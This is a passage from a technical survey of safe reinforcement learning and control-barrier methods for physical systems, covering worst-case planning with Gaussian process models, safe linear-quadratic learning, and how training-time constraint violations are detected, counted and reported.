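| Possible values of b | Largest accepted push | Tube after the push |
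|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.27 to 1 |
| 0.95 to 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 1 |
| 0.95 to 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1 |
| exactly 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1 |

With b = 1, the push is also the distance the machine travels on average, so the usable part of the box grows from 63% to 93% in two excursions. If b had been 1.5, the first push would have taken the machine at most to the face of the box. The last 5% is the allowance for the disturbance, which more data cannot remove.

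### One run without resets

In this example the unknown is a single number. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea when the whole function that gives the next state is unknown. Its controller learns in one continuous run. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees often relied on resets. For example, in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2022), every episode starts from the same state.

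A Gaussian process supplies the set of models. With μ as its best estimate and σ as its standard deviation, the planner keeps all functions f that satisfy

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ √β σ(x, u)

for every state variable, everywhere, and at every update so far. The factor is

√β = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ)),

where n is the number of state variables, s is the size of the noise, and K is a matrix that describes how closely related the measured points are. B is a known bound on the size and roughness of the true function. With these values of β, the true dynamics remain in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. For six state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, √β is 5.1 before any data arrive, and it grows as they do. Cheng and colleagues' filter used two standard deviations, but that gives 95% confidence only at a single point.

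The theory also requires a known bound on the noise, limits on how fast the dynamics and the uncertainty can change from one state to the next, and a safe set in which to start. A known controller must keep the machine in that set under every model, and the planner must be able to steer the machine between any two states in the set within a fixed time. The safe set plays the same role as AutoSafe's ellipsoid, except that the machine may leave it for the duration of a plan.

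To explore, the planner looks for a plan that is safe under all the models and, under at least one of them, visits a state where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The real machine may never reach that state, because it does not follow the chosen model exactly. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the plan is still informative. If the machine stays close to the predicted path, it reaches the uncertain state or one near it. If it strays, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the machine has collected data there.

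Exploration stops when no such plan is left. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- the states and actions stay within their limits at all times
- exploration ends after at most N plans
- the planner can then certify essentially every policy that keeps a margin ε from the limits and that it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

The last condition excludes, for instance, a fast manoeuvre whose slower versions all fail. The cap N is the largest number for which

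N/(βγ) ≤ C/ε_c²,

where ε_c is the uncertainty above which a measurement counts as informative, γ is the most information that N plans' worth of measurements could provide, and C depends on the noise and the length of a plan. The threshold that the planner uses in its search is higher than ε_c, to allow for the machine straying from the predicted path. A finite N exists because β times γ grows more slowly than N for the usual smooth kernels. It can still be enormous. With two state variables, noise of 0.001, plans of 31 steps, ε_c = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is more than 7 million.

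Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if the machine has only one task. Before each plan, the practical algorithm, SageDynX, therefore calculates the highest reward possible under any remaining model and a reward it can guarantee under all of them. If the two are close enough, it stops exploring and returns to the safe set to carry out the guaranteed policy. Otherwise it explores in a direction that suits the task. It plans again as soon as it has an informative measurement, without first returning to the safe set, because the rest of the old plan still provides a way back.

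A second theorem guarantees that the final policy achieves nearly as much reward as the best policy that keeps the margin ε. The guarantee covers rewards only over a finite planning horizon and assumes that the model is already accurate to within ε_c inside the safe set.

### A drone in a box

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation, with ten random seeds per task. In one task, a drone moving in a vertical plane had to trace a heart while all six state variables stayed in a box. The box allowed 5 metres either way for position, 2 metres per second for velocity, 1 radian per second for rotation and a full turn for the angle. The planner looked 31 steps, or 3.1 seconds, ahead and checked each plan under 15 sampled models.

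The drone's limits show why a plan has to end in a safe set. Its two propellers together supply at most 10 N, and the 1 kg drone needs 9.81 N to hover, so it can slow a fall by only 0.19 m/s². From the permitted speed of 2 m/s it would need 10.5 metres to stop, but the box is 10 metres high. A planner that checked only the box could accept a fall that the drone could not stop. SageDynX prevents this by requiring every plan to end close to rest.

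One baseline never updated its model, and another explored for 500 steps before attempting the task. Both accumulated about ten times as much distance as SageDynX from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX had a similar advantage on a race track, where the second baseline explored for 1,000 steps, and it never violated a constraint on either task.

These runs are good evidence that the method learns efficiently, but they do not test the safety theorem. The theory requires tighter constraints when the number of sampled models is finite, but the experiments left out this tightening and instead used enough models to keep the machine safe. The theory also allows for models that are harder to learn than the drone's, which consisted of 21 known functions with unknown weights. Learning started with measurements at 256 points on a grid covering the whole box, with two values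 for each of the eight state and action variables. On a real drone, someone would have to collect these measurements before the safe run began, and some would probably come from states that are hard to recover from.

Planning is fast enough at this scale. A plan for the car took 32 milliseconds on average on a computer with a graphics card, and the car's steps were 60 milliseconds apart. Planning still took more than 100 times as long as Kushwaha and Biron's one-step filter.

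### How loose the bounds are

The theory assumes that a difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most L per step. If L is above 1, the bounds grow exponentially with the length of the plan. In a third experiment, which used a pendulum with steps of 0.015 seconds, L is 1.147 in the theory's measure of distance. Over 31 steps, the bound allows a small difference to grow 70-fold, but the real growth near the bottom of the swing is about threefold. Prajapat and colleagues note that the growth becomes much milder if L is below 1, which a stabilising controller and a better measure of distance can achieve.

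More state variables also loosen the bounds. For a common smooth kernel, any method needs at least on the order of

(1/ε²)(ln 1/ε)^(n/2)

measurements to get within ε of the best safe performance, while the guarantee for SageDynX has 2n in place of n/2. At ε = 0.01, the two differ by a factor of about 100 for two state variables, but by almost a million for six.

The number of sampled models grows even faster. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a number M that is enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that at least one sample is close to the true dynamics everywhere:

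M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ))).

The term e^(−φ) is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process, centred on zero, stays within the tolerance of zero everywhere. If this probability is 1 in 100, B is 2 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives about 2,200 samples for one state variable, 1.6 million for two, and 5 × 10¹⁷ for six. The drone experiment used 15 samples. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to samples drawn before any data arrive, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. Their own method learns in episodes and limits only an expected cost, which is the weakest of the three guarantees.

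Data cannot confirm the smoothness assumption either. If the designer chooses B too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the set of models from the start, so the tube guarantees nothing. A smooth kernel also represents abrupt changes in motion badly, such as when a foot strikes the ground. The safe starting set also requires prior knowledge, although a rough model may be enough. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from a linear approximation that a controller can stabilise, and learns the remaining nonlinearity while the system runs.

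### Keeping a linear system in an interval

In simple systems, theorists can calculate more exactly what safety costs a learner. They measure this by regret, the extra cost that the learner accumulates compared with a good controller that knew the dynamics from the beginning. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study one state variable that follows

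next x = ax + bu + noise,

with a and b unknown. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of x² and u², and the expected next state, ax + bu, must stay between a lower and an upper limit. Controlling the temperature of a room is one example.

The algorithm is safe with high probability, and its regret over T steps grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in general, even without constraints. Earlier safe methods achieved T^(2/3), which is 10,000 over a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T.

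The constraint restricts early exploration. The designer has to supply a controller that keeps the expected state slightly inside the limits, and for the first √T steps the algorithm adds a random push of 1/log T in either direction. When T is a million steps, the algorithm adds pushes of about 0.07 for the first 1,000.

Later, a tight constraint can speed up learning. Suppose a = b = 1, the limits are −1 and 1, and the controller is u = −0.5x. Because the ratio of action to state is fixed, the effects of a and b can't be separated, as in the barrier filter's training data. But if noise carries the state to 3, the usual action of −1.5 would give an expected next state of 1.5, which is above the limit. The algorithm has to use −2 instead, which changes the ratio and allows a and b to be estimated separately. When the noise is large compared with the interval, such corrections happen often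 enough for the error in a and b to shrink in proportion to 1/√t. When the noise is small, corrections are rare and the problem is almost unconstrained.

The controller used for comparison must also obey the limits, so regret doesn't measure the performance permanently lost by staying within them. The limits apply to the expected state, not the actual state. If the expected state is exactly on the upper limit and the noise is symmetric, the actual state lands beyond the limit half the time. If the noise is bounded, the designer can keep the actual state within the original limits by enforcing limits that are tighter by the maximum size of the noise.

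Schiffer and Janson leave open the case of several state variables, partly because one action may not bring every variable back in a single step. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, achieve √T regret in many dimensions under a weaker constraint, which must hold with probability 1 − δ at each step. With δ = 0.01, this allows an average of 10,000 violations of each limit in a run of a million steps. Their algorithm also starts from a known safe controller. It calculates the policy that would be best under favourable assumptions, then blends it with the safe controller until the result passes a pessimistic test.

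### Where a run has to end

A machine that learns in one continuous run almost never returns to exactly the same state, which makes it hard to measure how the noise varies across states. SageDynX avoids the problem by assuming a fixed bound on the noise. The alternative is to repeat runs from the same starting conditions, but that requires a way to return the machine to them.

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) make returning to the starting conditions part of the problem. The designer specifies a safe region and a reset region, from which the machine can return to those conditions. The size of the reset region depends on the machine. A drone can usually restart from almost anywhere during training, but a batch chemical reactor can often restart only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

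The learner starts with at least one control law known to be safe and to end in the reset region. From repeated runs, it estimates the probability that each other law is safe and the probability that it ends in the reset region. It tries a new law only if both probabilities are high enough after subtracting an allowance for uncertainty. Among the laws that qualify, it picks the one with the most uncertain estimates.

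In the simulation, a point had to stay in a square extending 10 units from its centre in each direction and finish within 2.5 units of that centre. Random disturbances were strongest around the point (5, 5). Brogat-Motte and colleagues let the learner try 1,000 control laws at each of four levels of permitted risk, then tested its predictions on laws from the whole range.

| Permitted risk | Mean squared error, safety | Mean squared error, reset |
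|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, but much of it is probably harmless. Far from its data, this kind of model predicts values near zero, so it treats untried control laws as unsafe. If most of them are safe, the errors will be about this large. The strict learner therefore rejects many usable laws, but its errors are mostly on the cautious side.

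The guarantee applies to each moment of a run separately, not to the run as a whole. For sufficiently smooth systems, it requires a number of runs per control law that grows with the cube of the number of laws. With 1,000 laws, that is on the order of a billion runs per law. The experiment used 200 simulated runs to estimate the probabilities, and the whole procedure took less than 32 minutes.

Strict limits can also end exploration early. If every route from the known control laws to another group of safe laws passes through laws that are too risky, the learner never reaches that group. Prajapat and colleagues' theorem excludes unconnected policies for the same reason.

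## How a violation is detected and counted during training

A planner that guarantees no violations and a constrained learner that is allowed 25 per episode both need a test for when a violation has occurred. For a box, this test is just one comparison per face at each sample. The result also depends on how often the test runs, how accurately the state is measured, and what the experimenter counts as one violation.

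### Violations between samples

For their cart-pole and quadrotors, Kushwaha and Biron used *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark introduced by Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021). It checks the constraints once per control step. In a typical cart-pole setup, the controller acts 50 times a second while the physics engine computes 1,000 states a second, so the benchmark checks only every twentieth state.

A short excursion can fall between two samples. Suppose a mass is at position 0.9998, just below an upper limit of 1, and is moving right at a speed of 0.1 while the controller brakes at 10. After t seconds its position is

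0.9998 + 0.1t − 5t².

At the next sample, 0.02 seconds later, the mass is back at 0.9998 and moving left, so both readings are safe. But the position peaks at 1.0003 halfway between them, and the mass spends 0.0155 seconds outside the box, more than three quarters of the interval.

If the deceleration never exceeds a, the position between two samples T seconds apart can rise at most aT²/8 above the higher reading. Here that limit is 0.0005, so the example is the worst case. Testing against 0.9995 instead of 1 would detect every such excursion but would also cause some false alarms. Sampling twice as often cuts the required margin to a quarter.

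Control theorists distinguish safety at the sample times from safety at all times. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) works with safety at the sample times, the weaker property, and notes that safety at all times typically requires a stricter barrier condition. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) derives such a condition from a bound on the error that can build up between samples. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) limits the change in h from one sample to the next and adds a small buffer, so the relative degree need not be known. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) covers constraints of high relative degree, such as position limits, for a controller that holds each command constant until the next sample.

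Another option is to keep the condition unchanged and accept a slightly larger safe set. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that an expanded safe set is forward invariant if the error from holding the command between samples is small enough. This suits a machine whose stated limits include a safety margin, but not one with a wall exactly at the limit.

### Noise and guard bands

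A simulator can check for violations using the true state, even when the experimenter adds noise to the controller's observations, as Yuan and colleagues' benchmark allows. On hardware, the check has to use sensor measurements.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. A mass at 1.005 is outside the box, but 31% of its readings are below 1. To catch more violations, the designer can set the alarm to trigger at 1 − g, where g is called the guard band.

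| Guard band g | Violation at 1.005 missed | Safe position 0.97 flagged | False alarms in 500 samples at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 7% | 2.3% | 11 |
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 16% | 79 |

Factory inspectors face the same trade-off. ISO/IEC (2012), an international guide to conformity assessment, calls the chance of accepting a faulty item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a learning controller, the right balance depends on what the alarm does. A false alarm only reduces performance somewhat if it hands control to a fallback controller, but it makes a safe controller look unsafe if it is included in a published count. Even without a guard band, a machine that stays at 0.97 for 500 samples has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. A study that counted unsafe episodes would misclassify about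 half of these safe ones.

Averaging the last four readings halves the noise, but the average reflects where the machine was 0.03 seconds earlier. At a speed of 0.5, the machine moves 0.015 in that time, which is more than the standard deviation of a single reading.

Speed limits are harder to check when the machine measures only positions. Dividing the difference between two successive readings by 0.02 seconds gives a speed with a standard error of 0.71, which is too large to check a limit of 1. A model-based estimator reduces this error, but the remaining error can persist over many samples, so the guard band has to cover it. The distance ε in Ogri and colleagues' barrier condition is such a guard band, and they could only estimate how large it should be.

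### Signals after the fact and early warnings

The basic test detects a violation only after it happens. Yuan and colleagues' benchmark returns the test results to the learning program at every step, and the program can record them as a flag, convert them into a cost, or end the episode. In the tasks used in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), a violation either incurs a cost or ends the episode.

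Penalizing a violation, either directly or through a Lagrange multiplier, changes the controller's later behaviour but doesn't protect the machine during the current violation. Ending the episode triggers a reset, which takes no effort in a simulator but may require a person on hardware. A fallback controller can prevent the violation, but only if the danger is detected early enough.

One such warning comes from predicting the state. If the mass in the unit box has a braking limit of 1 and is coasting right at a speed of 0.8, it needs a distance of 0.32 to stop, so a test of its predicted stopping position triggers the warning at 0.68. That is 0.4 seconds, or 20 samples, before the mass would reach the face if it kept coasting. Since 0.68 is also the last position from which full braking can keep the mass inside the box, a digital controller should trigger slightly earlier.

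The barrier value can give this extra time. While the mass coasts, h = 1 − p − v²/2 falls by 0.016 per step. With η = 0.1, the barrier condition allows h to fall by at most a tenth of its value per step, so the alarm comes once h is below 0.16, at position 0.52.

Both warnings depend on the model's accuracy. A third signal is the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual next state. A residual larger than the margin shows that the model is less accurate than the filter assumes, but it does not always endanger the machine. Kushwaha and Biron prove that the barrier condition fails only if the error towards the face exceeds the margin plus the surplus, the amount by which the action exceeded what the filter's inequality required. With a margin of 0.01 and a surplus of 0.05, the condition still holds after an error of 0.03, because the error is below 0.06.

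The surplus was smaller than the margin on 69% of steps for Walker and 99% for HalfCheetah, the two running robots. The margins covered 97% and 95% of the errors on those steps, but the barrier condition failed on 1.9% and 4.8% of all steps. An alarm that compares the error with the margin plus the surplus would detect exactly these failures.

A filter that needs slack gives a warning before the action is carried out. Kushwaha and Biron's filter used slack on 10.6% of steps in the narrow corridor, where it failed, and on 0.3% in the square, where it kept every test episode safe. The adjusted margin they used for the running robots is a slower signal, because it tends to rise while more than 5% of errors exceed it. They calculated these quantities to explain their results, but a controller could also monitor them as it runs.

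If the residual is too large when the machine is near a face of the safe region, the fallback controller should take over. If the machine is farther inside, the controller can stop updating the actor, which may be learning from a faulty model, and let the model keep learning from the new data.

### Controllers that fail outside the box

A controller built on the logarithmic coordinate has no valid output after a violation, because the coordinate is undefined outside the box. Software typically returns "not a number", which spreads to the command and, if learning continues, to the weights of the actor and critic. Sensor error can cause this even while the machine is inside the box. For example, if the upper limit is 5 and the true position is 4.99, an error of 0.02 can give a reading of 5.01. The designer should therefore check each reading before transforming it, and either replace an outside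 reading with one just inside the box or switch to a fallback controller.

Cohen and Belta's protective term is still defined outside the safe set, but there it pushes the state further out. For limits of −1 and 1, the slope of their barrier changes sign at the boundary, so at x = 1.01 with a gain of 0.001, the term produces an outward command of about 500. Their theorem excludes such states, but a system under digital control can reach them between samples.

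### What counts as one violation

Kushwaha and Biron's filtered controllers for Walker broke the speed limit on 2.4% of steps, and 80% of their episodes contained at least one violation. The controllers therefore look much safer when violations are counted by step than by episode. They also meet the usual budget of 25 violating steps per 1,000-step episode, with an average of 24.

Zhang and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget, and the violation magnitude as the average excess in those episodes. The magnitude can rise while the learner improves. If four episodes exceed the budget by 5, 5, 5 and 45, the magnitude is 15. If the learner then eliminates the three small overruns, the magnitude rises to 45, although the total excess falls from 60 to 45.

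A cost can also depend on the size of a violation. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, each step over a speed limit adds the same cost, however large the excess, while the cost of rising above a height limit grows with the excess. A budget of 25 therefore allows different behaviour in different tasks.

Ending an episode at the first violation limits it to one counted violation. Suppose a controller stays inside the box for 99 steps and would then remain outside through step 500. The episode contains 401 violating steps if it runs to step 500, but only one if it ends at step 100. If every episode follows this pattern, ending early also fits 10,000 episodes into a million training steps instead of 2,000, so there are five times as many unsafe episodes. *CAPSULE* (2026) attributes the higher violation counts for all algorithms on HalfCheetah to episodes there not ending at a violation.

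Some studies count a violation whenever the learner proposes a forbidden action. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the share of training steps on which this happened, even though the system corrected the action before execution. By that convention, Kushwaha and Biron's HalfCheetah controllers would have a violation rate of at least 86%, because the filter changed that share of their actions, although the robot itself exceeded the speed limit on almost no steps.

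*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes that reach the goal without a violation, which combines safety and success in one measure. The count stays comparable when a change in the environment makes the safe route longer and so alters the reward. But it does not distinguish a learner that crashed in 900 other episodes from one that stood still in them.

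Violation counts labelled "during training" can also exclude the training episodes. *CAPSULE* reports results from ten evaluation episodes after each update, and Tomilin and colleagues also measure cumulative overshoot in evaluation episodes. Evaluations often leave out the random variation that a learner adds to explore, as Kushwaha and Biron's do. A count from evaluation episodes therefore measures how safe each successive policy was, but not how much damage a real machine would suffer from the actions it carried out while exploring.

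Tests of finished policies vary widely in size. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as a violation if any step violates a constraint, and tests on 100 new episodes. If none of them is a violation, the true risk could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an equally strict rule to 10,000 episodes per method, spread over ten trained controllers. With no violations, the bound on the controllers' average risk would be 0.03%. The paper also reports the largest violation, which distinguishes a robot that strayed by a millimetre from one that strayed by a metre.

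The number of training runs also matters. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for final scores was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. An average can also hide one bad run. When Kushwaha and Biron trained the critic on filtered actions, an average of 18% of cart-pole tracking episodes were unsafe, because one of the five runs was unsafe in 92% of its episodes.

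### How often a learner goes over budget, and for how long

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, propose measures for a learner that repeatedly exceeds its budget and recovers. They divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and count an epoch as a violation if its average episode cost is above the budget.

- Violation frequency is the share of violating epochs after the first 30% of training.
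- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of an overrun until the cost is back within budget.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the average costs in six successive epochs are 20, 30, 40, 28, 24 and 23. The overrun starts in the second epoch and ends in the fifth, so the time to safety is three epochs, or 60,000 steps.

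Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO) adds a correction to the Lagrangian method whenever the cost is over budget. If g is the excess and G measures how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters, the shortest step back to the budget is about g/G long. An excess of 10 requires a step of about 2 when G is 5, but only about 0.5 when G is 20. CSPO scales its correction accordingly, to avoid overshooting where the cost is steep.

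Belouadah and colleagues trained each method for 500 epochs on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table gives the average time to safety, followed by the number of violations, for four of the tasks. APPO is a Lagrangian method with an additional quadratic penalty, and Ant is a four-legged robot.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 3.1 / 66 | 4.1 / 116 | 7.1 / 112 | 21.5 / 215 |
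| Ant | 5.2 / 123 | 4.6 / 139 | 14.0 / 122 | 24.0 / 150 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 / 101 | 4.2 / 135 | 9.7 / 140 | 8.1 / 79 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 / 40 | 3.2 / 84 | 26.3 / 110 | 35.7 / 117 |

Each counted violation must be a single epoch over budget rather than a separate overrun, because 112 overruns of seven epochs each would not fit into 500 epochs. If the counts cover the same period as the violation frequency, CSPO was over budget in 19% of epochs on Point Goal and PPO-Lagrangian in 32%.

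CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks, while APPO was faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Belouadah and colleagues attribute these exceptions to CSPO's caution where the cost is steep. On Humanoid, CSPO took 6.2 epochs to recover where the cost was steepest and 2.3 where it was flattest.

Time to safety can be misleading on its own. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian spent almost the same number of epochs over budget, but CSPO's overruns were much shorter. CSPO must have had more of them, roughly 24 compared with PPO-Lagrangian's nine. An overrun that lasts until the end of training has no time to safety, so a study has to state how it treats that case. Reward preservation has a different weakness, because returns usually rise during training. FOCOPS scored 1.03 on Ant and CSPO 1.00, but FOCOPS had 24 epochs to improve before each recovery was complete.

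None of the three measures shows how far the cost exceeded the budget. CSPO's final cost on Ant was 24.5, so a small fluctuation could push an epoch over the budget.

### When the benchmark breaks its own limits

Kushwaha and Biron's audit of Safe-Control-Gym found that the benchmark silently replaced the quadrotors' configured ranges of starting states with its defaults. About a third of the 2D episodes and two thirds of the 3D episodes then started outside the angle limit, which can make the violation count wrong before the controller has acted.

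No controller can prevent a violation when an episode starts outside the safe region. If a third of episodes start there, even a perfect controller has 33% unsafe episodes, and one that fails in 30% of the remaining episodes has 53%. The 30-point difference between them therefore appears as only 20 points. Counting unsafe steps instead favors controllers that return to the safe region quickly, which is a different skill from staying inside it.

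The default figure-eight path for the 3D quadrotor exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. A controller that followed the path perfectly would therefore have exceeded the limit just as often, while one that lagged behind could have recorded fewer violations.

Kushwaha and Biron restored the configured ranges, drew every starting state from the middle half of each permitted interval, and scaled the reference path by 0.7. The repeated experiments also led them to withdraw a claim that the cart-pole had no violations. In the corrected evaluation, the earlier PPO-based learner broke a cart-pole limit on about 14% of steps. Running the basic test on the starting states and reference path before training would have revealed both faults in the quadrotor tasks.

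### What a study should report

To make its violation counts interpretable, a study should report at least:

- every limit, and which of them the method protects
- how often the test runs, whether it uses true, measured or estimated states, and any guard band
- the share of starting states and of the reference path that lie outside the limits
- the length of an episode, and whether it ends at a violation
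- the number of violating steps and of unsafe episodes, with the totals, separately for the actual training episodes and for the final policy
- the largest violation and, if there is a cost budget, how often and by how much the learner exceeded it
- how often a filter or fallback controller intervened, and how often a filter used slack
- the number of training runs, and the result of the worst one.

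## Barrier methods and constrained reinforcement learning compared and combined

The six approaches differ in how much the designer must know before learning starts, and in what that knowledge buys.

| Approach | Needed before the first step | Promise, and when it starts | Shape of the safe set | Input limits | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of coordinates | The form of the model; good starting weights | No violation while learning stays stable; proved only once the data identify the unknown constants | A box around the target | Outside the proof | Formulas, plus errors at about 100 simulated points |
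| Protective term | The effect of the input; a barrier of relative degree one | No violation, from the start | Any set with a suitable barrier | Outside the proof | One formula |
| Barrier filter | A model, a bound on its error, and a barrier for each limit | No violation at the next step if the margin covers the error; from the first filtered step | Any set with suitable barriers | Respected, but any slack cancels the promise | A small quadratic program, under 0.2 ms in one study |
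| Constrained reinforcement learning | A test for violations | Average cost within budget, for the trained policy | Any set that a sensor can test | Respected | One pass through a network |
| Certified fallback controller | A stabilising controller and its invariant set | No violation, from the start, if the model is accurate enough | Usually an ellipsoid inside the box | Respected by design | A matrix product and a network pass |
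| Worst-case planning | Bounds on the noise and on the roughness of the dynamics; a safe starting set | No violation with probability 1 − δ, from the start | Any set that the planner can check | Respected | An optimisation over many steps and models, 32 ms in one test |

Every safety guarantee that holds from the first step depends on something the designer already trusts, such as an error bound or a stabilising controller. Constrained reinforcement learning requires the least prior knowledge, but it guarantees only that the trained policy will satisfy the constraints on average. Kushwaha and Biron's review describes a similar trade-off, in which filters that combine barrier and Lyapunov conditions give the strongest protection but scale worst to large systems, while Lagrangian methods scale well but protect only on average.

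### Is a violation during training tolerable?

Each of Anderson's runs had 8,000 failures. On a laboratory cart-pole, resetting after them would take 133 hours at one minute per reset, even if nothing broke. This is the best argument for barriers, because a learner that discovers the limits by crossing them does its damage during training, before it has a final policy.

Constrained reinforcement learning can keep training violations off the machine by training the policy in a simulator and deploying it only when it is finished. This works as long as the policy stays fixed after deployment. If the policy keeps learning on the machine, violations are physical again, and a cost budget does not prevent the first one.

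Barriers may also reduce the number of samples needed for learning. Kushwaha and Biron put the reduction at 30–60% on pendulum and car-following tasks, compared with 10–25% for methods that only add safety terms to the reward. These figures come from separate studies, and Kushwaha and Biron warn that differences in benchmarks, constraints and measures rule out most direct comparisons.

### Is there a model good enough for a barrier?

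A barrier filter needs a model that at least roughly predicts an action's effect, and a barrier that the actuators can enforce. Advocates of constrained learning can point out that many machines have neither, and that a poor barrier can reduce both safety and reward.

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes soft actor-critic with hand-made barriers among the methods it compares. This combination had no violations in lane keeping, but its violation score was 4.2 in adaptive cruise control, 8.7 on a pendulum and 31.1 on a quadrotor. Its normalised return was negative on all four tasks.

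The same paper's barrier for navigation tasks shows how much a hand-made formula can assume. With the sign convention used so far, it is

h = d − r + 0.3 dd/dt,

where d is the distance to the centre of the nearest hazard and r is the hazard's radius. A robot heading straight for the hazard at a speed of 1 may therefore come within 0.3 of its edge before it has to slow down. If it can brake at 2, it stops in 0.25. If it can brake only at 1, it needs 0.5 and runs into the hazard. The number 0.3 is a guess about the brakes.

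When a constrained learner trains in a simulator, advocates of barrier methods can fairly point out that the designer already has a model and can use it to build a filter or to check each action by simulating ahead. However, a policy can tolerate moderate errors in the simulator if the simulated masses and delays varied during training, whereas a filter's guarantee requires a bound on those errors.

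Constrained learning does not solve the problem of model error either. When Kushwaha and Biron made their 3D quadrotor 5% heavier, both the filtered and the Lagrangian controllers failed in every episode. Performance also depends on the sensor, and Tomilin and colleagues found that learning safe policies from images remains largely unsolved.

### Does the barrier cover every limit that matters?

A barrier filter does not enforce limits that have no barrier, as Kushwaha and Biron found with their 3D quadrotors. In constrained reinforcement learning, a single cost signal can cover every limit.

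Some limits are also awkward to write as barriers. Suppose a motor may use at most 100 joules per episode. To make this limit a face of the box, the designer must add the energy used so far as another state variable, whereas a constrained learner treats energy as another cost.

One sensible approach is to use barriers for the limits that protect the machine from damage and a Lagrange multiplier for the rest. On the 3D quadrotors, this combination achieved about the same reward as the multiplier alone, so the reason to add a barrier filter is to protect the machine.

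### Why studies disagree about filters and Lagrangian methods

The term "control barrier function (CBF) filter" can refer to very different designs. Kushwaha and Biron included speed in their barriers for position limits, while Cao and colleagues used only the distance to each face of the safe region, a distance that the force cannot change directly. The model matters as much as the barrier. Kushwaha and Biron's margins covered far fewer model errors before they collected better data.

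How well Lagrangian methods appear to perform depends on the budget and the length of training. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable of the constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested, although none was best on every task. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) found that the same method had violations on all 11 of their tasks, with average costs between 0.25 and 153. But they allowed no cost, trained for 5 million steps instead of 500 million, and had a simulated opponent push the robot. Under the usual budget of 25, ten of those 11 results would have counted as safe. A budget of zero also handicaps the method because the multiplier can then never fall, as Wagner and colleagues pointed out.

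### Filtering during training and removing the filter afterwards

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, apply a barrier filter during simulated training so that the policy learns to respect the constraint without it. The filter has a single linear condition, a·v ≥ b, where v is the proposed velocity, a is the gradient of h, and b = −αh. With only one condition, the quadratic program has an exact formula for its solution. If the proposal breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with

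v_safe = v + (b − a·v)a/‖a‖².

For example, if α = 2, a robot 0.1 from a wall may approach it at a speed of at most 0.2, so the formula reduces a proposed speed of 1 to 0.2.

The reward also includes a safety term,

min(a·v − b, 0) + e^(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

If h is a distance, then a has length 1 and the first part is minus the size of the correction. Both parts therefore penalise larger corrections, but the exponential part levels off at −1 while the first part keeps falling. In the example, with σ = 0.5, the total is −0.8 − 0.92 = −1.72. Yang and colleagues multiplied this term by 100 in their navigation tests, where progress towards the goal earned at most 20 per step.

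In those tests, a simulated robot had to cross a walled square with obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which it succeeded.

| Training | Filter at deployment | No filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

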